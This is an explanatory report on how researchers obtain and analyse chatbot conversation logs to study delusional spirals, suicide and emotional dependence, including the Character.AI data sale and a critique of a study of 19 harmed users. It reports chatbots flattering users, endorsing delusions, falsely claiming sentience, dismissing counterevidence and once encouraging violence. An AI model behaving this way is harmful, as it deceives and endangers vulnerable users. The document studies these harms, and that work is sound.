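| Safety flags | Whom did the company's own system pick out, and whom did it miss? |
| What happened after a flag | Did anyone step in, and did it help? |

A chatbot's replies depend partly on its system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. Some chatbots also draw on memory, a store of notes about the user that carries over to later conversations. Users rarely see either in full. A reply that seems to endorse a delusion for no apparent reason may be repeating a note from three weeks earlier. Replies also depend on the model version, which a chat log may not fully identify. A 2025 log labeled GPT-4o may not show whether the replies came from the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew or from the version before it.

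The product tests may be the most valuable item on the list. Companies routinely give a new version to a random share of users and compare the groups, so they have already run experiments that outsiders can't afford. Suppose a company gives a more flattering version to a million users and keeps another million on the old one. At the rate OpenAI published for suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% of users a week, the company's system would flag about 1,500 people on the old version. If the new version raised that rate by a tenth, the system would flag about 1,650 people on the new one. That gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce, so one week of data would be enough to detect it. False alarms would also distort this comparison less than an estimate of prevalence, because they would occur in both groups.

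Even complete company records wouldn't show what happened to users away from the screen. OpenAI, for example, generally doesn't know who went to hospital or stopped seeing friends. The Center for Humane Technology wants transcripts linked across each anonymised user's sessions, which researchers could match with demographic details, health scores or measures of loneliness. Companies could supply the transcripts, but researchers would have to collect most of the other data from the users themselves.

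### Asking users for their chat logs

In data donation, users download their own chat logs and share as much as they choose with researchers. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the method's growth to European data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Because researchers are in contact with the donors, they can add a questionnaire or a clinical interview, so they don't have to infer a user's state from the same messages they use to judge the chatbot.

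Outside researchers lose a lot of data when collecting it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated during an earlier survey.

| Stage | People | Share of those surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 303 | 100% |
| Consented to donate | 167 | 55% |
| Gave usable transcripts | 130 | 43% |
| Remained after the removal of pure role-play | 110 | 36% |

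The 37 people who consented but gave nothing usable had sent only screenshots of conversation fragments. Nguyen and colleagues then removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of storytelling, in which a character's despair may not be the user's. Only 63 of the 130 donors had usable timestamps, and their median history covered 0.1 days, or a little over two hours. The mean was 92 days because a few people donated very long histories. Most of these histories are therefore too short to show whether dependence grows over months.

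Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom (21%) donated their chat histories. The histories contained 464,687 messages, about 2,000 per donor. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 1,300 hours, so the researchers used language models to summarise and classify the text. The logs showed use that the survey had missed. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the model classed as companionship.

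People who say they will donate their data often don't. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate but only a third of those succeeded, roughly 27% of the whole group. Users who trusted researchers were more likely to finish. With chatbots, donated logs would look healthier than average if people who are ashamed of a virtual relationship refuse to donate, or if people who are unwell give up on the export instructions. The logs would look worse than average if people who are angry with the company are especially keen to help.

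A team that surveys everyone before asking for logs can check for some selection bias by comparing donors with refusers on loneliness, hours of use and psychiatric history. A paper that gives the number of donors but not the number of people asked is suspect. Gaps in an export may mean the donor deleted something. Screenshots are a poor substitute for full logs because people tend to capture the most striking moments.

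### Consent and the CANDOR system

Zhao and colleagues argue that a single yes or no to handing over a whole archive is too crude. They built CANDOR, a donation system for sensitive data, which works as follows:

1. The research team registers a study and creates a separate upload link for each participant.
2. The participant, who has already consented to the study, reads what the files may contain and what researchers might infer from them, then chooses which platforms, types of data and dates to share.
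3. The files travel over an encrypted connection to a public-facing server, which deletes its copy once a protected internal server has received them.
4. Software written for that platform puts the data into a standard form and removes names, places, email addresses, links and numbers where it can recognise them.
5. Approved researchers match the data to questionnaires or medical records through a code. The list connecting codes to names stays with the study team and out of the files used for analysis.

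CANDOR also records what each participant chose to leave out, so an analyst can distinguish a month someone withheld from a month when they didn't use the product. Its worked examples are Google searches, TikTok viewing and Spotify listening. A chatbot study would need new software for each company's export format, revised whenever the format changed.

Other systems process more of the data on the participant's own device. Dona, which handles messages from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, sends researchers details such as the time and length of each message but never the text. A similar tool would suit a study of how long, or how late at night, people talk to a companion app, but it could not detect sycophancy, because that requires analyzing the wording. If researchers followed Zhao and colleagues' rule of collecting the least intrusive data that can still answer the question, many studies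 would not need to collect text at all.

Consent is hardest to obtain from the people researchers most need to study. Someone in the middle of a delusion may be unable to judge the risks of donating data, or may think the researchers are conspiring against them. It would be safer to ask after they recover, or to ask again then and delete everything if they refuse. Teenagers usually need a parent's permission, and many will say no if asking means a parent learns about the conversations. Both companion-app collections above covered only adults.

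The choice of software also affects who receives the conversations. Nguyen and colleagues ran open models on their own machines so that no conversation went to an outside company, and they paraphrased every excerpt they published. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for some of their classification. The company hosting a model normally receives the text being classified, so the consent form should name that company. Readers should also know that Munmun De Choudhury, a co-author of both the CANDOR paper and the study by Nguyen and colleagues, sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being, although this doesn't undermine the donation figures.

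### Why long logs are hard to anonymise

A chat log can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a user lives in a town of 50,000 and mentions being a nurse, having twins and having moved from abroad. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 20 came from abroad, and these traits are unrelated, we would expect 0.5 residents to fit all three (50,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 50 ÷ 20). The user is probably the only one. A log of 2,000 messages may contain dozens of such details, and a colleague or former partner would need only a few to recognize the user.

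Automatic tools for removing identifiers miss nicknames, local references and combinations of harmless facts, such as that a user is a nurse and has twins. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep data under access controls even after removing identifiers. Removing more information also destroys evidence. A program that deletes every personal name will delete the name a user gave the chatbot, or the name of the dead brother the chatbot claimed to be. Researchers can keep some of this information by giving each name its own label, used throughout, and shifting all of a person's dates by the same number of days. Neither step hides combinations of facts that could identify someone.

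Publishing whole logs is rarely justified, even when donors agree, because the logs may also describe partners, relatives and friends who have not agreed. Researchers can instead publish their software, coding instructions and recruitment methods, and let an outside team check the labels inside the protected system.

### Support groups and lawsuits

Researchers can find severe cases faster through support groups. The Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson started in Quebec in 2025, brings together people who say a chatbot drew them into delusions, as well as their relatives. If a severe delusional spiral affected one user in 10,000, a team recruiting at random would need 10,000 users to expect a single case. Through a support group, the team could reach many such people, some of whom have kept their full logs.

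But people join such a group because they think the chatbot was to blame. Those who blame an illness, still hold the delusional belief or recovered without telling anyone are unlikely to join. Members also hear one another's stories, which may affect how they describe their own. Their logs can show how a spiral develops but not how often one occurs. If a paper reports that a certain kind of reply appears in 80% of such logs, that figure applies only to the people who came forward, not to users in general.

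Lawsuits can expose records that no user could export. The family of Adam Raine found his ChatGPT conversations after his death and quoted from them in court. According to the Center for Humane Technology's account of the filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months. The chatbot discouraged him from talking to his family and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The family also states in its complaint that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Outsiders almost never see such flags, which help show what a company knew and how it responded.

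The six-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because chatbots write more than their users do. In the logs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the average reply had 38 words and the average user message about 20. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also counts as a mention. The ratio could therefore come from a chatbot that repeatedly encouraged a boy to die or from one that repeatedly tried to stop him, and no one can tell which without reading the passages. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that the family's excerpts lacked context. It filed fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't compare them with the excerpts.

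Court cases are also few, slow and extreme. They typically involve a death or serious injury, a family that found the conversations and a lawyer who thought the case could be won. Many end before trial. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, reports that the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI in 2024 over his death and that the suit was settled in October 2026. After a settlement, the public usually never sees most of the company's internal documents.

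### Public collections and terms of use

WildChat is the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models through a web page and recorded the conversations of people who agreed. The collection is free, and anyone can repeat an analysis of it. The Center for Humane Technology objects that much of it comes from obsolete models and that people who are happy to publish their chats may not be typical. People who wanted a months-long relationship with a chatbot would probably have used their own account, where the chatbot could remember them, rather than this web page. WildChat is therefore good for trying out a classifier, but a low rate of emotional dependence in it would be weak evidence about ChatGPT's regular users.

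A company's terms of use can obstruct a study even when users are willing to take part. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI prohibited using its services to classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, or to infer sensitive facts about them. Read strictly, this would stop a researcher from asking ChatGPT to label donated messages for loneliness, although OpenAI ran a loneliness classifier on its own users in its study with MIT. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer emotions, with an exception for medical or safety reasons that might cover this kind of research. Rules against deception and bypassing safeguards also make it unclear whether researchers may pose as users in crisis to run tests.

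Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers, so it's unclear how many studies the terms have stopped. They propose a standard addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Until companies accept one, a team can label messages with an open model on its own computers, keep a dated copy of the terms and get legal advice before testing a product. When a published comparison leaves out a popular chatbot without explanation, the chatbot's terms may be the reason.

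### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that it had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. The company planned to sell its platform together with its users' conversations. The California Department of Justice counted more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). If each active user has one account, at least 9 million of those accounts went unused in a typical month, so the 21 million would be a poor denominator for a rate of harm.

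A company with enough money could bid for the package, which included much of the data researchers lack. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) lists chats, user profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or physicians. Universities had no right to request these conversations for research.

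The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it on 14 November. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, then identified the backer as the investment firm Octave Advisors.

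The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and of chats that users had written as minors. They asked the court to at least exclude those chats from the sale. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would have had no duty to honour requests to delete data. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Department of Justice, called the policy ambiguous and noted that a chatbot had told users it would share nothing without their permission. At the office's request, a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, was appointed on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

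Smirks and Pangs won the auction. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs will receive adults' chat histories, which the company says is so that those users can keep using the service, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026. State regulators still oppose the sale.

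Excluding the minors' data meets much of the states' objection. But the announcement does not explain what will happen to those records, and if the company destroys them, some of the best evidence of how teenagers used a companion app will be lost. Jones wants the court to examine the models too, because a model can retain personal information from the conversations used to train it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies, including WW International and its Kurbo programme for children in 2022, to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect those users but would also prevent anyone from testing how the models respond to a distressed teenager. The court could have an independent custodian hold a sealed copy for a limited time, although some families would reasonably want every copy destroyed.

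### The privacy objection

The objections to selling these conversations also apply to sharing them with researchers. People wrote them believing nobody would read them, and they didn't consent to their use in research, even for a good purpose. A university server can be hacked, and a court can sometimes order researchers to hand over records. A leak could reveal someone's abuse, sexual fantasies or suicide attempt to an employer or a violent partner.

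Outsiders' access to conversations could also change what people are willing to write. Some users confide in a chatbot because they feel they can't tell a person, and they may stop if they think a stranger will read their words. Research that links each user's sessions over months also gives companies a reason to keep conversations they would otherwise delete. Nguyen and colleagues warn that long-term safety monitoring carries surveillance risks.

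The Center for Humane Technology thinks leaving the data entirely in the companies' hands is even riskier than sharing it. That is a good argument for outside checks, but not for copying millions of private conversations. The privacy objection seems decisive against any bulk transfer of transcripts without consent, including to a university. It is much weaker against totals that identify nobody and logs that informed adults choose to donate. The more careful proposals for regular access rely on one of these two kinds of data.

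### Proposals for regular access

The Center for Humane Technology describes two ways to give researchers access to company data. In one, the companies would build a shared system that researchers can query, modeled on the Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers submit questions and receive only the answers. A chatbot researcher might ask how many users showed signs of delusion in the month after an update, compared with the month before.

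The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel don't make the drugs under study. Chatbot companies would be answering questions about their own products, so an auditor would have to check the answers, for example by creating test accounts with known conversations and seeing whether the system counts them. Chat logs also lack the diagnosis codes found in medical records and contain only text, so each query would depend on a classifier with unknown errors, as OpenAI's weekly rates do.

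The other route is data donation on a much larger scale. UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers and gives approved researchers from any country access to their data. If the admission rate were 30 per 100,000 users a year, as in the invented example earlier, a group that size would produce 150 cases a year, compared with 0.3 in a trial of 1,000 people. But only about one in 20 of those invited to join UK Biobank did so, and they were healthier than the general population. A similar study of chatbot users could show which patterns of use tend to come before an illness, but it would give a poor estimate of how common that illness is among all users.

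The Center for Humane Technology wants to pursue both routes, and each could make up for a weakness in the other. Users who donate their logs to researchers could also ask the company to release its flags for their accounts. Researchers could then measure how often the flags were wrong and use that error rate to interpret totals for everyone else. The result would only be approximate, because the flags may work differently on people who don't donate.

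A cheaper approach would be to adapt medicine's system for reporting suspected side effects. Doctors and patients can report suspected harm from a drug to the FDA, and manufacturers must pass on the serious cases they learn of. A similar system for chatbots wouldn't need access to anyone's full chat log, and it could pick up harms nobody had thought to test for. However, the reports wouldn't show what share of users were harmed, and a wave of news stories could double the number of reports without any change in the risk. The system would also depend on clinicians asking patients about chatbots.

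In December 2025, state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has published, they asked for procedures to report incidents and for independent audits whose results the auditors could publish without the company's approval. The letter doesn't bind the companies, but attorneys general can sue those that ignore it.

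### What the law requires

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The companies must answer, but the FTC has to protect their trade secrets and doesn't have to share the data with researchers. These studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

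California and New York regulate companion apps. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* describes their laws as covering systems that simulate a continuing human relationship and remember past details, a description that might also fit a general assistant with memory. California's law, SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires operators to file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Operators must report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

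The count of referrals will be useful, but it won't give a rate of harm, because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, which cases they missed or what happened after a referral. The count could rise because more users are in distress, because detection has improved or because a chatbot mentions a helpline whenever someone seems sad. Companies also don't have to report delusions or emotional dependence.

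The European Union's Digital Services Act goes furthest towards giving researchers access. Approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to the public, including serious harm to mental well-being. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, but Davidson and colleagues found it unclear in January 2026 whether the law covers language models. If the Commission designated only the search function, companies and researchers could still dispute whether the law covers conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search. Those probably include many of the most private conversations.

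Europeans can request a copy of their own data from a company whether or not it has been designated under the Digital Services Act. That right should extend to any risk score the company has assigned them, so a data donation study could help its participants ask for theirs. Such requests may be the only legal route to the records of smaller companies. Character.AI, with 12 million monthly users worldwide, was far below the Act's threshold for designation.

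## Analysing the conversations of people who were harmed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), the first in-depth study of delusional spirals, examined the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of them came to the study through a support group or journalists. The Stanford-led team released a preprint in March 2026 and published the paper at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. OpenAI supported the project with a gift and free use of its models, and Google also provided free use of its models. The results reflect poorly on ChatGPT, so there is little sign that the money softened them.

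### Who the 19 participants were

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey that asked volunteers to describe their experience and upload their chat logs. Other logs came from the Human Line Project. After the research came out, the project's founder said it had received 350 cases, according to Futurism. The researchers excluded non-English logs, logs they could not easily convert to text and logs without evidence of delusions. All 19 remaining logs contain delusions because of that last criterion, so their presence is not a finding.

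About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Only four participants gave their age and sex. Of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, so the study mainly covers an older ChatGPT model.

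The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Two people account for 48% of the messages, while five people supplied one conversation each. Moore and colleagues therefore average most rates across participants, so that each person counts equally. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of all their messages, but the average across participants was 9.1%, because these messages were concentrated in a few very long logs.

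The researchers also had to make choices that affect the results when preparing the logs. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT's export keeps both versions, so a conversation can have several branches. The researchers kept one branch of each conversation. They also left out hidden messages, such as system instructions, which users never saw but which may have influenced the replies.

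### From 53 codes to 28

A code is a label with a written definition, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings". Five of the researchers drew up 53 candidate codes by reading samples of the logs, noting recurring patterns and comparing them with psychiatric scales for psychotic symptoms. In three rounds, the team labelled messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and rewrote the definitions where the labels differed. The team chose the final 28 codes because the behaviour they describe was common in these logs or potentially harmful. Each code has examples and counterexamples, and many exclude fiction and role-play.

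An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message together with the three before it and scored each code from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a yes. The cutoff was 9 for codes about suicide and violence, and for a few others. A higher cutoff removes doubtful labels but misses more real cases. The judge also had little context. If a user had explained 50 messages earlier that they were writing a novel, the judge's input would not include that explanation.

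### What a kappa of .566 means

The researchers checked the judge on 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages that the judge had flagged and ten at random. Three of the researchers rated each message without seeing the judge's label. The judge's label matched the majority's on 436 messages, or 77.9%.

As with OpenAI's clinicians, some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

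κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge marked 53.4% of the messages yes, and the human majority marked 34.1% yes. Two raters guessing at those rates would both say yes 18.2% of the time (0.534 × 0.341) and both say no 30.7% of the time (0.466 × 0.659), so chance agreement is 48.9%. Correcting for this gives a kappa of .566.

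Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same label. All three humans agreed on 413 messages, and only one of the three pairs agreed on the other 147, so the observed agreement is 82.5%. The humans said yes 34.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 54.8% (0.345² + 0.655²), and kappa is .613. By a common convention, values from .41 to .60 are "moderate" and values from .61 to .80 are "substantial".

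The judge therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but its percentages can still be inaccurate because it made 116 false positives and only eight false negatives. It flagged 49 of the 280 randomly chosen messages, while the human majority flagged 25. Averaged over all the codes, its rates may be about twice those human readers would give.

The quality also varied greatly between codes.

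| Code | Judge said yes | Humans agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot implies it is sentient | 14 | 13 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 18 | 15 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 12 | 9 |
| User endorses a delusion | 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 |
| Chatbot gives the user's ideas grand significance | 13 | 4 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 10 | 3 |
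| Chatbot discourages violence | 10 | 3 |

Each row is based on only 20 messages, so the figures are rough. For one code, the chatbot dismissing counterevidence, neither the judge nor the human majority marked any of the 20 messages as positive. Agreement was 100%, but without positive cases we can't tell whether the judge can recognise the behaviour. A study that relies on an LLM judge should report this table for every code behind a main result, with at least 100 flagged messages per code.

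### What hand review changed

Two of the researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the earlier check, humans had agreed with eight of ten flags for each code, but that sample was too small to reliably show that the judge was much worse at flagging violent thoughts.

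The review removed false alarms but could not find missed cases, because it excluded the roughly 180,000 user messages that the judge had not flagged. If just one in every 2,000 of those messages was suicidal, the judge missed about 90, more than the study found. It probably did miss some, since the cutoff was high and people often refer to suicide indirectly. The counts of 69 and 82 are therefore best read as minimums.

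### Sycophancy, sentience and romance

Chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, according to Moore, Mehta and colleagues' summary of their published paper (2026). The preprint also gives this figure, but the figure in its introduction is more than 80%. The most common form was praise or encouragement, in 65% of messages. Chatbots also attached grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages and restated what the user had said in 36%.

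These numbers partly measure an agreeable style. A good tutor also encourages students and restates what they say, and a judge given four messages often can't determine whether praise is deserved. The "grand significance" figure is particularly doubtful. If humans would confirm only 4 in 13 of those labels, the true rate would be closer to 12%. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29% of their messages, compared with 15.5% for users. This is better evidence of harmful agreement, although some of those labels are wrong too, and chatbots may score higher partly because they tend to write longer messages.

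The evidence on sentience is stronger, because humans nearly always confirmed those labels. Chatbots implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages, and every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One participant showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

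The preprint gives the number of participants who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot as all 19 in one place and 15 in another, and the published summary gives 15. An appendix to the preprint may explain the difference. It shows that 15 participants sent at least five romantic messages, so the other four may have sent between one and four. Humans rejected a quarter of the judge's labels for this code, so one or two flagged messages are weak evidence, and 15 is the better figure.

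Moore and colleagues also report that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. This figure is a ratio of odds, so the probability rose by a smaller factor. If the usual probability were 25%, the odds would rise from 1 to 3 to 7.4 to 3, a probability of 71%, which is less than three times as high. The comparison also mixes people who had a romance with a chatbot and people who didn't. Within a romance, almost any message is likely to precede an affectionate one, so the ratio does not isolate the chatbot's response to a particular message. Comparing messages from the same user would be more informative.

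### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10% of cases, or about seven messages. A reply can count in more than one of these categories.

According to the published summary, chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence in 33.3% of cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. A figure in the preprint has the same numbers, but a sentence in the preprint gives 17% as the rate for encouraging or facilitating violence. Whoever wrote that sentence probably copied the rate for discouragement by mistake.

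That result is much less certain than the result on users' violent thoughts, because the researchers checked by hand what users wrote but not most of the replies. Humans had confirmed only three of ten labels for facilitating violence and three of ten for discouraging it, so both rates could be too high. One encouraging reply can also count twice if a user sends two violent messages in a row. Only two participants sent more than four violent messages, and only three sent more than four suicidal ones, so a few conversations could shift the percentages considerably. Jared Moore, the paper's first author, called these conversations "edge cases" within the group, Futurism reported.

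An individual reply can be a serious failure even if the percentage is uncertain. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted to burn the staff, do it with her beside him.

### Do romantic messages make conversations longer?

Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages tend to come before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted this regression:

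log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining conversation length after a message with the code to the length after a message without it. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after a message without one. Claims of sentience and statements of grand significance also predicted longer conversations.

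The researchers suggest that these messages may keep people talking, and they write in their conclusion that such themes "promoted" very long conversations. It is at least as plausible that long conversations lead to these messages. If people only declare love after about 200 messages, and conversations end for unrelated reasons, every declaration would occur in a conversation at least that long, while ordinary messages would come from short conversations too. Declarations of love would then be associated with longer conversations without prolonging them.

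Controlling for the fraction completed doesn't solve this problem. Halfway through, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Once the fraction is fixed, the number remaining depends only on the total length, so the regression mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. A better test would take all conversations that reached, say, message 50 and measure how much longer those that already contained a romantic message lasted than the rest. It should compare conversations by the same user, since some people write more than others. Even then, loneliness on a particular evening might lead a user both to declare love and to stay longer.

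### What 19 harmed users can and cannot show

Logs like these can prove that a type of reply occurs in a product people use. They record the chatbot's words, so the evidence doesn't depend on the memory of someone who was unwell. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many of the 19 took part in these interviews, and their accounts matched their logs. The logs also show how a spiral develops, for example from writing a screenplay to falling in love with one of its characters, so researchers can use them as realistic material for tests.

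These logs can't show how common spirals are, because the sample was recruited through a support group. In the 19 selected logs, 15.5% of user messages endorsed a delusion. That figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users, which measures something else in a different group.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that sycophancy contributed to the harm. Suppose 90% of harmed users received frequent praise from their chatbot. If 60% of similar unharmed users did too, the odds of frequent praise would be six times as high among the harmed users (9 to 1 compared with 1.5 to 1), which would be some evidence that praise contributed to the harm. If the figure for unharmed users were also 90%, there would be no association, but the harmed users' logs would look the same.

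Doctors often deal with this problem through a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Here, researchers could recruit unharmed ChatGPT users who match the harmed users in age, model and hours of use, and apply the same 28 codes to their logs. Moore and colleagues have published the codes and the software, so the main obstacle is finding the logs. A difference between the groups would not prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since a user who brings up grand theories will tend to get grander replies. But if there were no difference, sycophancy would be a much weaker explanation.

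Some of the team's public statements go further than this evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports the researchers' view that spirals result from chatbots affirming users' odd or grandiose ideas. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the logs are not a test of it. The researchers also recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming sentience or expressing romantic interest. The case against claiming sentience doesn't depend on what causes spirals, because such claims mislead users.

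### Does the user or the chatbot sustain the delusion?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a follow-up study of the same 19 people, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages to look for influence in each direction between person and chatbot. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modelled how much a delusional message raised the odds that later ones would be delusional too. In their model, the effect of each delusional message fades over the following turns, and the effects of messages that come close together add up.

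| Influence | Strength of one push (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated push (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1.09 makes the odds about three times as high. The user's influence on the chatbot is by far the strongest at first but fades within a couple of turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages starts out weaker, but it lasts longer and has the largest cumulative effect. In these logs, users tended to trigger sudden rises in delusional content, and the chatbot sustained that content by staying consistent with what it had already written. This fits how language models work, because a chatbot computes each reply from text that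 includes its earlier replies.

A version of the model without any influence from chatbot to user fitted the data much worse. Mehta and colleagues treat this as evidence of a feedback loop, rather than of a chatbot merely echoing a delusion the user would have had anyway. Their reasoning is based on Granger causality, in which one series of events "Granger-causes” another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past allows. The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than real causation. For example, a long discussion of a supposed discovery in physics could produce delusional messages from both sides simply because the topic hasn't changed.

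Errors in the labels could also distort the comparison. Human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the "delusional" labels on chatbot messages and a third of those on user messages, but the model treats every label as correct. The higher error rate for users would tend to make their influence look weaker than it is. The LLM judge was also given the three preceding messages when it labelled each one, so a delusional message might have made the next one more likely to be labelled delusional, which would exaggerate how long an influence lasts. Relabelling a sample of messages without the earlier context would show how large this effect is.

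If the main result holds, a safety test should check whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. A test that starts from an empty conversation can't measure this. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) have since used these logs to build a test for new models.

### Dependence among companion-app users

Two other analyses examined Replika and Character.AI transcripts donated by companion app users, whom researchers had recruited whether or not they had come to harm. The analyses share a co-author, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang, and seem to draw on the same collection of transcripts, so they are not independent evidence.

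Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm. Three to five of the researchers labelled each transcript by hand, and they kept the labels that a majority chose. Their agreement was good, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of .76. This statistic is similar to kappa but allows the number of raters to vary.

| Finding | Count | Share |
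|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with at least one sign of overreliance | 72 of 114 | 63.2% |
| User messages with at least one sign | 1,243 of 12,726 | 9.8% |
| Transcripts with a sign of emotional dependence in particular | 16 of 114 | 14.0% |
| Transcripts with observable harm | 12 of 114 | 10.5% |

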